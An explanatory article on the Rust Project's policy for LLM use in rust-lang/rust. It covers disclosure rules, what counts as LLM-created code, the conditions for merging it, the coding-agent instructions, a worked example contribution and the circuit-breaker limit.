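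The Rust Project now lists an "LLM policy team" under the Council and describes it as a group of Council-selected maintainers who work on the project's LLM policies. This is very probably the committee that Scherer proposed, under another name. It was missing from the project's full list of teams on 20 August, and a news roundup by the Rust Project (2026) on 31 August mentioned the policy but not the team. The Council therefore probably formed it in late August or later, though a team can exist for a while before it is listed.

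It is unclear who the group's members are, exactly when it formed, or what decisions, if any, it has made. It is also unclear whether the Council gave it full power to write and edit policy, as Scherer had proposed, or only the power to draft policies for others to approve.

The August policy for rust-lang/rust stays in force until the project-wide team sets its own policy, which would take precedence, unless the ratifying teams or the Council change it first. The project-wide team may have better information about members' opinions than Nelson did, because a participant in the project's *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy* thread announced a survey of maintainers and recent contributors that would ask for more than a yes or no to LLMs.

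## What may contributors use an LLM for, and what is banned?

The Rust Project's policy lets contributors use LLMs freely if nobody else sees the output, but restricts or bans most public uses.

| Use | Rule |
|---|---|
| Asking questions, private summaries, private review, personal tools | Allowed without disclosure |
| Experimental PRs that nobody is meant to review | Allowed; disclosure recommended |
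| Machine translation | Allowed with disclosure; discouraged without the original text |
| Trivial changes | Allowed with disclosure |
| Looking for bugs | Allowed with disclosure if the user personally verifies the bug |
| Review bots | Allowed with disclosure if a maintainer has approved the bot |
| Other code intended for merging | Allowed only under the conditions of the experiment |
| Comments, issue texts and PR descriptions | Banned, unless quoted, marked and accompanied by words that stand alone |
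| Documentation, safety comments and diagnostics | Banned, except for trivial changes |
| Processes that require an LLM | Banned |
| LLM review in place of human review | Banned |

Some of these bans also cover harmless uses. In the pull request, jyn514 acknowledged this and preferred to ban too much rather than too little, because simple rules are easier to understand and moderate.

### Private use

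A contributor can ask an LLM how part of the compiler works, or have it summarize a long discussion, check a draft for mistakes, or write a small tool for their own computer. They may also ask it for several possible fixes to a bug, learn from them, and write their own fix from scratch.

Contributors do not have to disclose any of these private uses. This fits a principle Nelson stated in the announcement, that nobody except the author has to read LLM output unless they choose to. Private use takes no reviewer time, and the project would have no practical way to detect it.

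The permission ends when the output becomes public. For example, a contributor may ask an LLM to summarize a thread of 300 comments about a new library function and use the summary to catch up. But if they paste it into the thread to help others, they break the ban on LLM-written comments, even if the summary is accurate and labeled as written by an LLM.

The policy allows contributors to quote LLM output in a comment if they mark it clearly and the comment still makes sense without it. For example, a contributor could write that the only open question seems to be what a function should do with an empty list, and quote an LLM's summary underneath. But the rule on private summaries bans reposting them publicly, with no stated exception for quotes. A cautious contributor would leave the summary out, and the comment may not need it anyway.

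Experimental PRs are the one kind of public LLM output that contributors don't have to disclose. Some of the project's tools, such as crater and perf, only work on code in a PR. Perf measures whether a change makes the compiler faster or slower, so someone with an idea for speeding up the compiler can open a PR with LLM-written code just to measure the effect.

Contributors have to mark the draft as an experiment, for example with "[PERF]" in the title or the comment "r? ghost", which requests a placeholder account instead of a real reviewer. The policy strongly recommends disclosing LLM use here too, so that anyone who picks up the draft later knows where it came from. If contributors remove the marking, they must disclose the LLM use.

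### Text that people have to write themselves

The ban on LLM-written comments applies to everything people post from a personal account, including issues and PR descriptions. It also covers audio and video that an LLM created or scripted. Nelson called pasted answers a breach of trust, because reviewers assume they are talking to a real person who wants to do their best work. The Rust Project's *Writing LLM-created code*, a page of the compiler's developer guide, extends the ban to commit messages, the short notes programmers attach to each set of changes. The policy itself doesn't mention commit messages.

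Documentation has a much larger audience than a PR comment. Someone who looks up a standard library function can't choose a version of the page that no LLM has touched, so under Nelson's principle a person must write it. The ban includes doc-comments, the notes in the source code that rustdoc turns into documentation pages.

The ban also covers safety comments, which Rust programmers put next to unsafe code to explain why it can't cause undefined behavior, for instance because an earlier line checked that an index is within the list. The compiler can't verify the explanation, so later readers rely on it when they change the code. The policy gives no separate reason for this ban, but a convincing explanation that is wrong could do a lot of damage.

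The policy is less clear about a one-line comment explaining, say, why a loop starts at 1. The ban covers "non-trivial" comments, and the examples are doc-comments, safety comments and ordinary comments that run to several paragraphs. A one-line explanation is not trivial in the policy's sense, since people could word it in many ways, but it isn't like any of the examples either.

Under the conditions of the experiment, the policy allows an LLM to help write the code that decides when the compiler shows a diagnostic, such as an error, but a person has to write the message.

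This also affects tests, because many compiler tests compare the compiler's messages with expected text stored in separate files. The Rust Project's *Agent instructions* for rust-lang/rust forbid coding agents from writing the expected text themselves. Once the user has written the new message in the source code, the agent may run an existing command that updates the files.

### Translations, small edits and bug reports

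The project decides case by case on uses that require disclosure. New contributors should expect more scrutiny than established ones, because they haven't yet earned their reviewers' trust.

The Rust Project's *pull request template*, the form that authors see when they open a PR, has two checkboxes. Authors tick one if they did not use an LLM to create any change in the PR, and the other if they did and have explained how. Someone who only asked an LLM questions about the code can tick the first.

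**A translated comment.** Imagine a contributor who writes an objection to a design in Portuguese and has an LLM translate it into English. They have three options:

- They can post only the Portuguese text. Nelson wrote that the project welcomes messages in people's native languages and doesn't require a translation.
- They can post both versions and disclose the machine translation, which is always acceptable.
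- They can post only the English version and disclose the translation. The policy allows this but discourages it.

The policy favors the original because machine translation can introduce misunderstandings. Another Portuguese speaker can correct these only by reading what the contributor wrote.

In the developer guide, the Rust Project's *getting started* suggests a translator for people who are unsure of their English, but warns against LLM tools that produce long, complex words. It adds that small mistakes can make people "seem more human". Asking an LLM to strengthen an objection as well as translate it also risks breaking the rules, because the result starts to look like an LLM-written comment, which the policy bans.

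**Trivial changes** are those that people could write in only one way, or in nearly identical ways, such as fixing a typo or replacing a word with a synonym. jyn514 considered dropping this exception, which would have made the policy simpler. But then a contributor who had let an LLM correct one misspelled word would have had to discard the PR, rewrite it from scratch or tell a "white lie".

Contributors using this exception must still disclose their LLM use by ticking the second box and explaining the corrected word. One participant in the project's discussion thread, *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy*, called this "probably overboard" and was open to relaxing it. Under the policy, contributors should also be careful with PRs that contain only trivial changes, since someone still has to review them.

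If an LLM gives a contributor a short program that supposedly crashes the compiler, the contributor must run it and confirm the crash themselves before reporting the bug. The policy then refers them to the project's guidelines for fuzzers, tools that find bugs by feeding software large numbers of generated inputs. Like fuzzers, LLMs can produce bug reports faster than maintainers can investigate them.

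Under the Rust Project's fuzzing guidelines, the contributor should:

1. check that the crash still happens in the latest nightly compiler;
2. cut the program down to a reasonably small example that works by itself;
3. search for existing reports of the same bug;
4. fill in everything that the bug report template asks for.

The guidelines also discourage people from reporting lots of bugs that involve the compiler's internal features.

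The contributor has to write the report themselves and disclose that an LLM found the bug. They may include the LLM's explanation of the cause if they mark it as a quote. The report that frustrated Jubilee Young, which had an LLM's analysis but no files to reproduce the bug, would break several of these rules.

The disclosure rule also applies to reviewers who report a flaw that an LLM found in someone else's PR, though authors may have an LLM check their own code without disclosing it. This difference makes sense because the PR's author may have to spend hours addressing the reviewer's comment, and it helps to know where the comment came from.

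### Review bots

A review bot is a program that posts an LLM's comments on PRs automatically. The policy allows these bots under four conditions:

- **Approval:** a maintainer has to approve the bot before it posts anything. One approval is enough, so maintainers don't have to check every review.
- **A separate account:** the bot needs its own GitHub account, clearly marked as an LLM. People may not post its reviews from their personal accounts, except as marked quotes with their own interpretation.
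- **Blocking:** every user must be able to block the account in the normal way. This rules out certain GitHub "app" accounts, which look like users but can't be blocked.
- **Advisory comments only:** a bot's comment can't hold up a PR unless a human reviewer endorses it.

The last condition makes a bot quite different from CI tests. If a test fails, the author normally has to fix the problem. If a bot comments that a loop might run once too often, the author can ignore the comment until a reviewer has looked at the loop and asked for a change. The reviewer is then responsible for the request and can't blame the LLM if the request is wrong.

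No team may treat an LLM's review as enough to merge or reject a change. A team may merge code with no review at all, but if it requires review, at least one person must do it. An LLM's review is probably better than none, but a team that relies on one might forget that no person has checked the code, while a team that openly merges without review knows this.

Authors also have to check their own code before they post it and after each change, whatever a bot has found.

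The Rust Project's *Reviewing with LLMs* warns that LLM reviewers often raise false alarms or focus on trivial details. It calls these "exhausting failure modes" and advises users to configure the reviewers to reduce both. LLMs also sometimes favor LLM-written code, especially code from the same model, so the guide advises against using the model that wrote a change as its only reviewer.

Where possible, the guide recommends using a linter, a conventional program that checks code against fixed rules. For example, a project may want contributors to start other programs with its own function instead of the standard `Command::new`. The guide recommends configuring Clippy, Rust's linter, to reject `Command::new`, rather than having an LLM search every PR for violations. An LLM can help set up the Clippy check, which costs less to run and also works for people who don't use an LLM.

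### Nobody should need an LLM to contribute

The policy bans processes that require an LLM, out of the same concern for people without one. It says the project wants to include contributors who choose not to use LLMs and to avoid making Rust "pay-to-play". If a step in preparing a PR required an LLM, volunteers might need a paid subscription to take part. Free models would solve only part of the problem, because some contributors reject LLMs on ethical grounds.

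The policy's example is AGENTS.md, a text file of instructions that coding agents read before they start work. Suppose a developer notices that agents keep putting new tests in the wrong folder and adds the right location to AGENTS.md. This breaks the rule if the location appears nowhere else, because a newcomer who doesn't use an agent has little reason to look in that file. The developer should describe the location in the documentation for humans, and AGENTS.md can then summarize it or link to it.

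rust-lang/rust has an AGENTS.md of its own, the *Agent instructions*, which turns this rule into a procedure. Before an agent adds guidance on how to work in the repository, it has to find the human documentation that the guidance is based on. If there is none, the agent must pause and ask the user to write some. An LLM may write the text of such agent files, unlike other documentation, as long as it adds no new rules for people.

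The file is allowed to restrict agents more tightly than the policy restricts their users, and it does. The policy lets authors start work on LLM-written code before they find a reviewer, as long as they have one before they open a PR for review. Under the Rust Project's instructions, an agent must refuse to make such changes until the user names a reviewer who has agreed to look at them. Users can avoid this stricter rule by writing the code themselves.

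### Uses that the policy doesn't list

The policy isn't meant to be exhaustive. It asks people with other uses in mind to talk to someone about them, and gives three rough defaults:

- Personal use is probably fine.
- Showing LLM output to people who haven't asked for it is probably banned.
- Basing a decision that affects others on LLM output requires disclosure.

For example, a volunteer might ask an LLM which old bug reports are duplicates and close some based on its answer. The third default would require the volunteer to disclose this, because closing the reports affects the people who wrote them.

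In the discussion thread, a contributor with repetitive strain injuries in both wrists asked about dictation software that uses an LLM to correct misheard words. Someone replied that the policy doesn't mention speech-to-text and that they would consider it allowed without disclosure. Another participant agreed, as long as the software only transcribes. For them, transcription could include working out from context whether a spoken "foo bar" means `foo_bar` or `FooBar`, but not writing code in response to a spoken request.

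The same contributor also asked about autocompletion, which saves them keystrokes when they already know what they want to write. The policy treats it like any other LLM output. Most completions are trivial, so contributors may use them but have to disclose them. But a participant who had used GitHub Copilot said its suggestions ranged from typo fixes to whole blocks of code, some of them "almost right yet subtly wrong". Contributors therefore have to judge each suggestion they accept rather than the tool as a whole.

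The replies in the thread are only opinions and don't bind moderators. Contributors who are still unsure whether something is allowed should ask the moderation team.

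## When does text or code count as created by an LLM?

Most of the policy's bans and conditions apply to text or code that is "originally created by an LLM", which the Rust Project defines as "text that was generated by an LLM (and then possibly edited by a human)". If an LLM drafts a function and a contributor then renames every variable, reorders the steps and replaces half of the lines, the function still counts as created by an LLM. So does a paragraph of documentation that an LLM drafted and someone spent an afternoon reworking.

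The definition is less clear about text that a contributor writes and an LLM then reworks. The policy's summary lists "refine" among the acceptable uses, but the Rust Project's instructions for coding agents forbid them to "generate or rewrite" comments, documentation or PR descriptions, apart from trivial changes. Contributors can safely ask an LLM to point out weak sentences and then fix those sentences themselves, but pasting in the LLM's improved version probably isn't safe.

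### Why editing doesn't change the answer

The policy's stated reason is that the origin of a text sets its initial style, and "that style is very hard to change once it's set". This is plausible, because people who edit a draft tend to keep its structure. In code, the draft settles how many functions there are, which cases get special treatment and what each part does. The Rust Project's guide to LLM-written code warns authors about unnecessary abstractions and about compatibility layers, which rustc doesn't need because its internal functions can change at any time. Someone who tidies the names in a draft could easily leave such a layer in place.

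The policy cites no evidence for this claim, which probably holds better for long texts than for short ones. A five-line function has little structure to preserve, and the project's automatic formatter sets its spacing and line breaks. An editor could also replace every line of a longer draft until none of its style was left. The result would still count as LLM-created, so style alone can't explain why no amount of editing changes that.

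A rule that accepted sufficiently edited text would require someone to decide how much editing was sufficient, and authors and reviewers would argue about it in one PR after another.

### Two identical files with different histories

The policy also links to an essay about copyright, *What Colour are your bits?* (mskala, 2004), for the reasoning behind the rule. In the essay, "Colour" means facts about a file's history that are not in the file itself, such as who made it and whether it is a copy.

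One of the examples is a recording of *4'33"*, John Cage's silent composition. A friend of mskala's made an MP3 of it by having a software synthesizer play another piece of the same length with the volume at zero, then compressing the result. Compressing a file of zeros would have produced exactly the same MP3. The friend claimed that only the synthesizer method made a real recording of the piece, because Cage specified how performers must make the silence.

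The friend was joking, but people often make this kind of distinction seriously. Two writers who publish the same four-word sentence by chance have done nothing wrong, but if one of them copied it without quotation marks, that writer is a plagiarist. In mskala's terms, identical bits can have different Colours, so examining the bits can't reveal which Colour they have. For example, the number 2 may come from rolling a die or from counting one's legs, and nobody can tell which by looking at it.

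If two contributors send rust-lang/rust identical ten-line fixes, but one typed the fix and the other accepted it from an LLM, the first can go through ordinary review, while the second needs disclosure and a reviewer who agreed in advance to look at it. A reviewer could not tell from the code which was which. Neither could LLM-detection software, which at best estimates how much the code resembles what LLMs usually write. The Rust Project's guide for reviewers lists some "obvious" signs of undisclosed LLM use, but they are all in PR descriptions and replies, not in the code, so the rule depends on contributors telling the truth.

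A label can record history that the code doesn't show, but mskala warned that labels are just more bits, which someone can remove. A version of this problem came up in June 2026, when walterhpearce objected in jyn514's pull request that the draft policy's "ai-assisted" label for PRs would exist only on GitHub, and not in the git history that comes with every copy of the repository. walterhpearce wanted to be able to find all the code a particular model had written, in case the project ever had to remove it.

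jyn514 thought such a removal was unrealistic, because later changes build on earlier ones. jyn514 also worried that outsiders might search a permanent record years later for people to harass. Another participant pointed out that bors copies PR descriptions into the history when it merges, so a disclosure written there would survive anyway. The adopted policy kept the label. The agent instructions forbid "Co-Authored-By" lines, with which some coding tools sign their work.

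Another of mskala's examples may explain better why Rust's maintainers care about origin. Whether a virus has infected a file depends only on the file's contents, but an infected computer can't check this reliably. Its owner therefore treats everything on it as suspect and reinstalls the system from the original disks, which removes the virus but also some clean files. Reviewers similarly can't measure directly whether an author understands a piece of code, and an LLM origin is a reason for doubt. Some authors do understand their LLM-written code, but the rule treats them like everyone else.

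### Trivial changes

The rules are lighter for trivial changes, which have only one possible wording or several nearly identical ones, because they leave almost nothing for the LLM to decide. The policy's examples include typo fixes, synonyms, Markdown links and "type signatures for a trait implementation".

The last example needs some explanation. A trait is a list of functions that a Rust type can promise to provide. The standard library's `Display` trait, for instance, is for types that a program can print as text:

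```rust
impl fmt::Display for Version {
    fn fmt(&self, f: &mut fmt::Formatter<'_>) -> fmt::Result {
        write!(f, "{}.{}", self.major, self.minor)
    }
}
```

The second line is the signature. `Display` fixes the function's name, what it receives and what it returns, so everyone who implements the trait writes almost the same line. In the third line, however, the author decides how a version number should look.

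Trivial changes still count as LLM-created, so contributors have to disclose them. The policy defines a trivial change only by how few ways there are to write it, and does not mention how hard the change was to find or what happens if it is wrong. Changing `<` to `<=` in a loop fits this definition, but deciding to make that change may be hard, and a wrong decision could make the program read past the end of a list. A cautious contributor would treat such a fix as ordinary LLM-written code.

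The policy names two legal ideas that inspired the exception. One is the **threshold of originality**, the minimum of creative choice that a work needs before copyright protects it. A novel easily passes, and a corrected spelling doesn't. The Rust policy applies the idea to a different question, since it uses the lack of creative choice to decide how much scrutiny a change needs, not who owns it. (GCC, an older collection of compilers, ties its own exception to copyright directly, according to the Russian-language news item *Проект GCC отказался принимать значимые фрагменты кода, созданные нейросетями* (2026).)

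The other is a court case about Android. Google had copied the declarations of many Java functions, the lines that give each function's name and inputs, and written its own code for what the functions do. According to Ochoa, in *U.S. Supreme Court Upholds Fair Use in Google-Oracle Software Battle*, Google copied 11,500 lines, and the justices ruled for it six to two in April 2021.

The policy summarizes the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Google LLC v. Oracle America* as a ruling that "copying API declarations is fair use", which is broader than what the Court decided. (An API is the set of functions that one program offers to others, and fair use permits some copying of copyrighted work.) The Court held that Google's particular copying was fair use because Google took only the lines that programmers needed to apply their existing skills in "a new and transformative program". It assumed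 "for argument's sake" that copyright protects such declarations, without deciding the question.

So the case doesn't establish that declarations lack originality. Java's designers could have chosen other names, but anyone who later wanted to be compatible with Java had to repeat the ones they chose. The signature in the example above is similar, because whoever designed `Display` chose it freely and everyone who implements `Display` now has to use it. For typos and synonyms, the threshold of originality is the better comparison.

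### Autocompletion and dictation

Code editors have suggested completions for names for decades. If a contributor types `scores.pu`, an editor can look up the functions that exist for lists and suggest `push`. This involves no LLM, so the policy doesn't apply. If an LLM suggests the same `push`, the completion is trivial and the contributor may accept it, but must disclose it.

A function completed by an LLM usually falls under the conditions for LLM-written code, even if the contributor knew exactly what it should do. Exceptions include a function that only returns a stored number and has one obvious form. The policy doesn't address a function that someone accepts one short suggestion at a time. Each suggestion may be nearly inevitable given the line before it, even though the whole function could have been written quite differently.

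In the forum thread *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy*, the contributor with injured wrists compared their use of LLM completion to older kinds of completion and saw "no room for slop there". But they also described using the same feature to turn a comment about what they wanted into a complicated command for ffmpeg, a video tool, that they couldn't have written themselves.

Another participant, who doesn't use LLMs, distinguished several ways an editor might use one. The editor might let an LLM rank conventional suggestions or pick one function from a list of valid ones, and this participant expected both to be allowed. It might also insert whatever a chatbot would have answered, or change the entire project with one keypress. GitHub Copilot's suggestions cover much of this range.

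The concession in the thread that disclosing trivial completions is "probably overboard" seems reasonable. Someone with painful wrists may accept dozens of one-word completions in a day and would have to disclose LLM use on nearly every PR, while a colleague who types the same words would have nothing to disclose. Reviewers would learn very little from these disclosures. But exempting all autocompletion would allow entire functions to go undisclosed, so the exemption would have to depend on the size or content of each suggestion.

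Dictation fits the definition less well. If an LLM turns speech into text, it has literally generated that text, but the speaker chose the words. People who replied in the thread considered the speaker's choice more important. Machine translation, which does require disclosure, differs because the software has to choose words in another language. Dictation software that tidies up sentences would be closer to translation, and software that writes code from a spoken request is a coding tool that takes spoken input.

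### A rename done by a script

Suppose a contributor wants to rename a function that the compiler calls in 400 places. The developer guide urges them to use a tool such as ast-grep, which matches code by its structure and applies one instruction everywhere, rather than ask an LLM to make all 400 edits. They may still use an LLM to write the instruction. This is safer because ast-grep makes the same change each time, whereas an LLM might also make changes nobody asked for.

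It is unclear whether an LLM created the resulting changes. Ast-grep made the edits, and the contributor may keep the LLM-written instruction on their own computer as a private tool that needs no disclosure. But the published changes follow directly from that instruction. This matters little in practice here, because each edit is trivial once the new name is decided. The contributor can also avoid the problem by disclosing the LLM's part in one sentence. If the edits also restructured code, the exception for trivial changes might no longer apply, and the contributor would need to ask.

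### A solution studied and then rewritten

Contributors may privately study an LLM's solutions if they then write "something from scratch" in their own style. This can seem inconsistent with the rule that editing can't change a text's origin, since the LLM's output came first in both cases.

The exception fits the argument about style, because a person who starts with an empty file makes their own decisions about structure. It also fits the comparison with copyright. Copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself, so a writer may learn from a book and explain the same thing in their own words. A close paraphrase is more likely to infringe. Similarly, a contributor who retypes an LLM's function from memory and changes a few names has hardly written it in their own style.

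The permission also serves Nelson's stated purpose for the policy, that people should have a mental model of the code, because someone who has to write the fix again will probably notice which parts they don't understand. Nelson added "No programmer tapes" after mentioning the influence of *Profession*, an Isaac Asimov story in which most people receive their job skills from tapes instead of studying.

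The exception applies regardless of where the idea came from. In its advice on disclosure, the developer guide says the project cares whether authors used an LLM to implement an idea or to come up with it. Yet an author who takes the whole approach from an LLM and writes the code personally can treat this as private use and not disclose it. A reviewer who asks why the author chose that approach may then find that the author never considered any others.

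The line between the two cases can also seem arbitrary. One contributor might spend a week reworking an LLM's draft until they understand every line, while another might read a similar draft for ten minutes and quickly write their own version. Only the first contributor has to follow the rules for LLM-written code, even though they may understand their code better. To avoid those rules, they would have to put the draft away and write the code again themselves.

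## When can code written by an LLM be merged?

Code drafted by an LLM can be merged without being rewritten from scratch, but only under a part of the policy that the Rust Project calls an experiment. The code must be "pre-arranged, non-critical, high-quality, well-tested, and well-reviewed", and the contributor must disclose the use of an LLM. Trivial changes don't have to meet these five conditions, but they still require disclosure.

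### A reviewer who has agreed in advance

"Pre-arranged" means that a reviewer has already said they are willing to review an LLM-created PR. Normally an author opens a PR and rustbot picks a reviewer. With LLM-written code, the author has to find a volunteer reviewer before opening the PR, and a new contributor has to talk to that reviewer before the review.

The policy suggests that authors show finished code to a possible reviewer by putting it in their own copy of the repository and posting a link on Zulip. They may also open a PR assigned to the placeholder account "ghost", but the policy discourages this. If an LLM-created PR appears in the ordinary queue without a volunteer reviewer, whoever receives it can close it. The Rust Project's guide for reviewers includes a closing message that asks the author not to reopen the PR until they have found a reviewer.

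This condition limits the number of LLM-created PRs to what reviewers are willing to spend time on, however fast LLMs can write code. It also closes some parts of the repository to these PRs altogether. Under the same guide, reviewers shouldn't merge changes to code they don't know well, even if its maintainer refuses to review LLM-created PRs. So if only two people understand a part of the compiler and both refuse, a volunteer from another area can't take their place.

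### Code that is unlikely to break soundness

A change is "non-critical" if it is extremely unlikely to cause a soundness regression, which would let safe Rust code cause undefined behavior where it couldn't before.

The policy's examples of changes that are "probably ok" all involve internal tools. Tidy checks the repository's files for style errors and other inconsistencies, `x setup` configures a contributor's copy of the repository, and linkchecker looks for broken links in the documentation. A bug in one of these would annoy people who work on Rust but wouldn't affect the programs that rustc compiles.

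The policy also names three areas where LLM-written changes are probably not acceptable:

- the trait system, which works out whether a type provides the functions that a piece of code needs
- MIR building, which translates programs into one of the compiler's intermediate forms
- the query system, which stores the compiler's results so that it can reuse them

If the query system reused an outdated result after a programmer edited their code, the compiler could build a faulty program without reporting an error.

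Many changes fall between these examples. The guide for reviewers notes that almost all of the compiler affects soundness in some way, but much of the repository isn't part of the compiler. In doubtful cases, it advises reviewers to reject LLM-written code for parts of the compiler "where wrong code does not look wrong". People will immediately notice a change that makes linkchecker report every link as broken, but a missing condition in the trait system may leave three lines that look perfectly reasonable.

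The guide lists the standard library among things outside the compiler, which could mislead reviewers. A mistake in the library's unsafe code can break soundness just as a compiler bug can. The policy's definition depends on the risk of a soundness regression, not on where the code is, so it also covers unsafe library code.

### Quality, tests and understanding

"High-quality" means that reviewers hold the code to at least the same standard as any other change. The policy's reason is that many people besides the author and reviewer will have to read it. The policy rejects PRs that make the codebase worse if they are "vibe-coded", a common term for accepting code from an LLM without reading it closely. The Rust Project's guide for authors advises them to begin with one PR at a time, make the smallest change that fixes the problem, and leave out unrelated cleanups.

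Code written by an LLM must meet a higher standard for tests than code written by a person. The author must cover every edge case that they or the reviewer can think of. If the part of the code they are changing has no tests, they must create a test suite or close the PR. Nelson wrote in the announcement that LLM-created PRs must have tests, "full stop", and the policy doesn't accept "writing the tests seems hard" as an excuse.

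The policy is this strict because LLMs make tests easier to write. Contributors who save time by having an LLM write code can reasonably spend some of that time on tests. Tests also let reviewers judge the code by more than its appearance.

Some code is hard to test because of its structure. For example, an internal tool may start another program and react to what it prints. To test this, someone might have to split the tool into smaller parts or write a fake version of the other program. An LLM can do either quickly, but a person has to decide whether the new structure makes sense. The Rust Project's instructions for coding agents therefore require an agent to stop and ask before it restructures working code to make it testable. If there is no test suite, the agent must ask whether to design one or give up on the change. It may not offer the code without tests.

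An LLM can also write a test that repeats its own misunderstanding of a bug. The guide for authors says to check that the test fails before the fix and passes afterwards, because a test that passes both times doesn't detect the bug. This check can't catch a test that expects the wrong result, so authors should also be able to explain why their test triggers the bug.

"Well-reviewed" means that both the author and the reviewer commit to fully understanding the code. The guide for authors lists questions they can use to test themselves before opening a PR. Authors should know when the bug happens and what causes it, what other fixes are possible, and which behavior the change doesn't affect. An LLM's explanation can be a starting point, but authors must be able to give their own. One of the questions is what they are still unsure about, and the guide encourages them to ask for help with it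 instead of guessing.

### Who is exempt from the soundness rule?

Members of the rust-lang organization, the project's group on GitHub, don't have to meet the "non-critical" condition, but they must still meet the other four. The policy lets authors and reviewers judge critical changes themselves. However, it strongly discourages using the exemption, because LLMs are very good at writing plausible code and tests often miss soundness bugs.

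PRs written before the policy took effect are also exempt from this condition, but not from the others. Nelson had complained about newcomers whose first PRs were risky optimizations to MIR, and in principle the exemption could help an old PR of this kind. But its author would still need to find a willing reviewer, and no one is required to review it.

The project's documents disagree about who may submit soundness-critical code written by an LLM.

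| Document | Who may submit it |
|---|---|
| The policy | Any member of the rust-lang organization |
| Nelson's announcement | An author who is already an expert in the area |
| The guide for reviewers | A member of the organization who is experienced in the area |
| The guide for authors | Nobody; authors should write such code themselves |
| The instructions for coding agents | Nobody; an agent may write only the test |

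The policy allows a rustdoc team member who has never worked on the trait system to submit an LLM-written change to it, but under the guide for reviewers, the reviewer is "required to close the PR". The policy forbids such a change from a university researcher who knows the trait system thoroughly but has never joined the organization, although the announcement suggests that the researcher could submit it.

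Nelson wrote that the policy "remains canonical", so its wording decides both cases. The rustdoc member may submit the change but will probably have trouble finding a reviewer, since the people who know the trait system can refuse for any reason. The researcher may not submit it even with a willing reviewer, because reviewers can't waive the policy.

The instructions for coding agents are much stricter than the policy. They treat as sensitive all code that computes or transforms types, constants, MIR, memory layout or the compiler's output, even if the bug is only a crash and the fix looks tiny. If an agent isn't sure whether code is sensitive, it has to stop.

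Before it stops, though, the agent has to find or write a test that fails because of the bug, run it, and leave it in place. A contributor who has found a soundness bug can therefore use an LLM to get a reliable reproduction, then write the fix themselves. An agent following these instructions may refuse to help a member who wants to use the policy's exemption.

### One contribution from start to finish

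Ana, a hypothetical contributor, writes Rust at work but has never changed rust-lang/rust. She notices that linkchecker ignores capitalization. If a page has a section called `#safety`, the tool accepts a link to `#Safety`, although a browser wouldn't find that section. Ana wants to fix this with an LLM.

She first searches for existing reports of the bug. If she finds one labeled E-easy, the guide for authors advises against using an LLM, because the project keeps those issues for people who want to write the code themselves. If the label is E-mentor, the guide advises her to ask first, since the mentor may not want to work with LLM-generated code. This advice isn't one of the policy's five conditions, but a newcomer who follows it and wants an LLM to write code needs to find a small, harmless problem that isn't set aside for beginners.

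Ana finds no earlier report, so she posts in #llm-mentoring, the Zulip channel where authors look for reviewers. (One contributor with over 100 PRs complained in *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy* about being sent to a channel with that name.) She describes her experience and the problem, as the guide requires, and adds an optional explanation of how she expects to fix the bug and test the result. Ben, a project member who knows linkchecker, offers to review the change.

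Ana tells her coding agent Ben's name and asks it for a test. The agent creates a small page with a section called `#safety` and a link to `#Safety`, and writes a test that passes only if linkchecker rejects the link. It runs the test, which fails because linkchecker accepts the link. The agent changes linkchecker only after seeing this failure, making it distinguish capital from lowercase letters, and the same test then passes.

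Next, Ana reads every changed line, not just her conversation with the agent. The agent has added an unneeded setting that restores the old behavior, so she deletes it. The guide also recommends having a different model look for faults at this stage. She runs the tests again and writes the commit message.

When she opens the PR, she writes the description herself, ticks the box for LLM use and explains what the LLM did. She adds "r?" and Ben's username to make him the reviewer. She doesn't list the tests she ran, because CI will run them anyway, and the guide for reviewers describes such lists as a typical sign of undisclosed LLM use.

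Ben begins by adding the label `ai-assisted`, which every LLM-created PR must have. All such PRs also appear in a private Zulip channel that every member of the rust-lang organization can read. Members may discuss there whether Ana's PR meets the conditions, but not her effort, her intentions or the way she communicates. Technical questions belong on the PR or in a public channel. The private channel exists to collect information about the experiment, and Ana's PR doesn't need its members' approval.

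Ben then asks about links that contain special characters. Web addresses often represent "é" as `%C3%A9`, which means the same as `%c3%a9`. Ana realizes that her fix would treat the two as different and reject a valid link. She replies in her own words, changes the code to convert such sequences before comparing them, and adds a test for this case. Ben now understands the change and is satisfied with it, so he posts "r+" and bors merges it.

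If Ana had sent the PR without tests, Ben could have skimmed it and asked her to add some before reviewing it. If he had doubted that she understood the bug, following the guide would have meant asking her to reproduce the bug or explain the fix, so that she did this work instead of him.

This is a lot of effort for a few lines of code. Ana could have studied the agent's solution, closed it and written her own version without needing to find a volunteer. Nelson recommended something similar in the announcement, telling authors they can ignore all the guidelines if they use LLMs to ask and check but not to create. The conditions probably matter most for changes that an author wouldn't want to write by hand.

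### The circuit breaker

Ana's PR also counts toward an overall limit on LLM-created code, which the policy enforces with a rule it calls a circuit breaker. If more than half of the PRs merged in a six-week window are LLM-created, the project stops merging new LLM-created PRs. The pause lasts at least ten days and continues until the share falls below half.

It is meant to prevent LLM-written code from overwhelming the codebase and to keep LLMs from becoming a de facto requirement for contributors. Six weeks is the length of Rust's release cycle, and ten days matches the waiting period in a final comment period. Without a minimum, the project might switch between allowing and forbidding these merges every few days. The pause should also give people time to discuss how the experiment is going, whether the project still includes contributors who don't use LLMs, and whether the policy needs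 to change.

The policy doesn't specify how long a pause would last, but a calculation with invented numbers gives an idea. Suppose the project has merged ten PRs a day, six of them LLM-created, for six weeks when someone first checks the LLM-created share. The 42-day window then contains 252 LLM-created PRs and 168 others.

During the pause, the project merges no LLM-created PRs, and six old ones drop out of the window each day. The project still merges four other PRs a day, so their number in the window stays at 168. After 14 days, 84 LLM-created PRs have dropped out, leaving 168. LLM-created PRs are then exactly half of those in the window, and the pause can end as soon as their share falls below half.

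With steady rates and an LLM share of *p*, the two numbers become equal after 42(2*p* − 1)/*p* days.

| LLM share before the pause | Days until the share is back to half | Length of the pause |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 7.6 | 10 days (the minimum) |
| 60% | 14 | about 14 days |
| 70% | 24 | about 24 days |
| 80% | 31.5 | about 32 days |

A pause lasts the minimum of ten days for any share below about 57%. If the share rises slowly and a program checks it daily, the program will stop merges as soon as the share passes 50%, so most pauses would probably last ten days. A sudden surge could cause a longer pause, because recent merges stay in the window for up to six weeks.

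The pause stops merges, but contributors can still write LLM-created PRs and volunteers can still review them. Dozens of finished PRs might be waiting when the pause ends. Merging them all at once could push the share above half again, and the policy has no rule for this.

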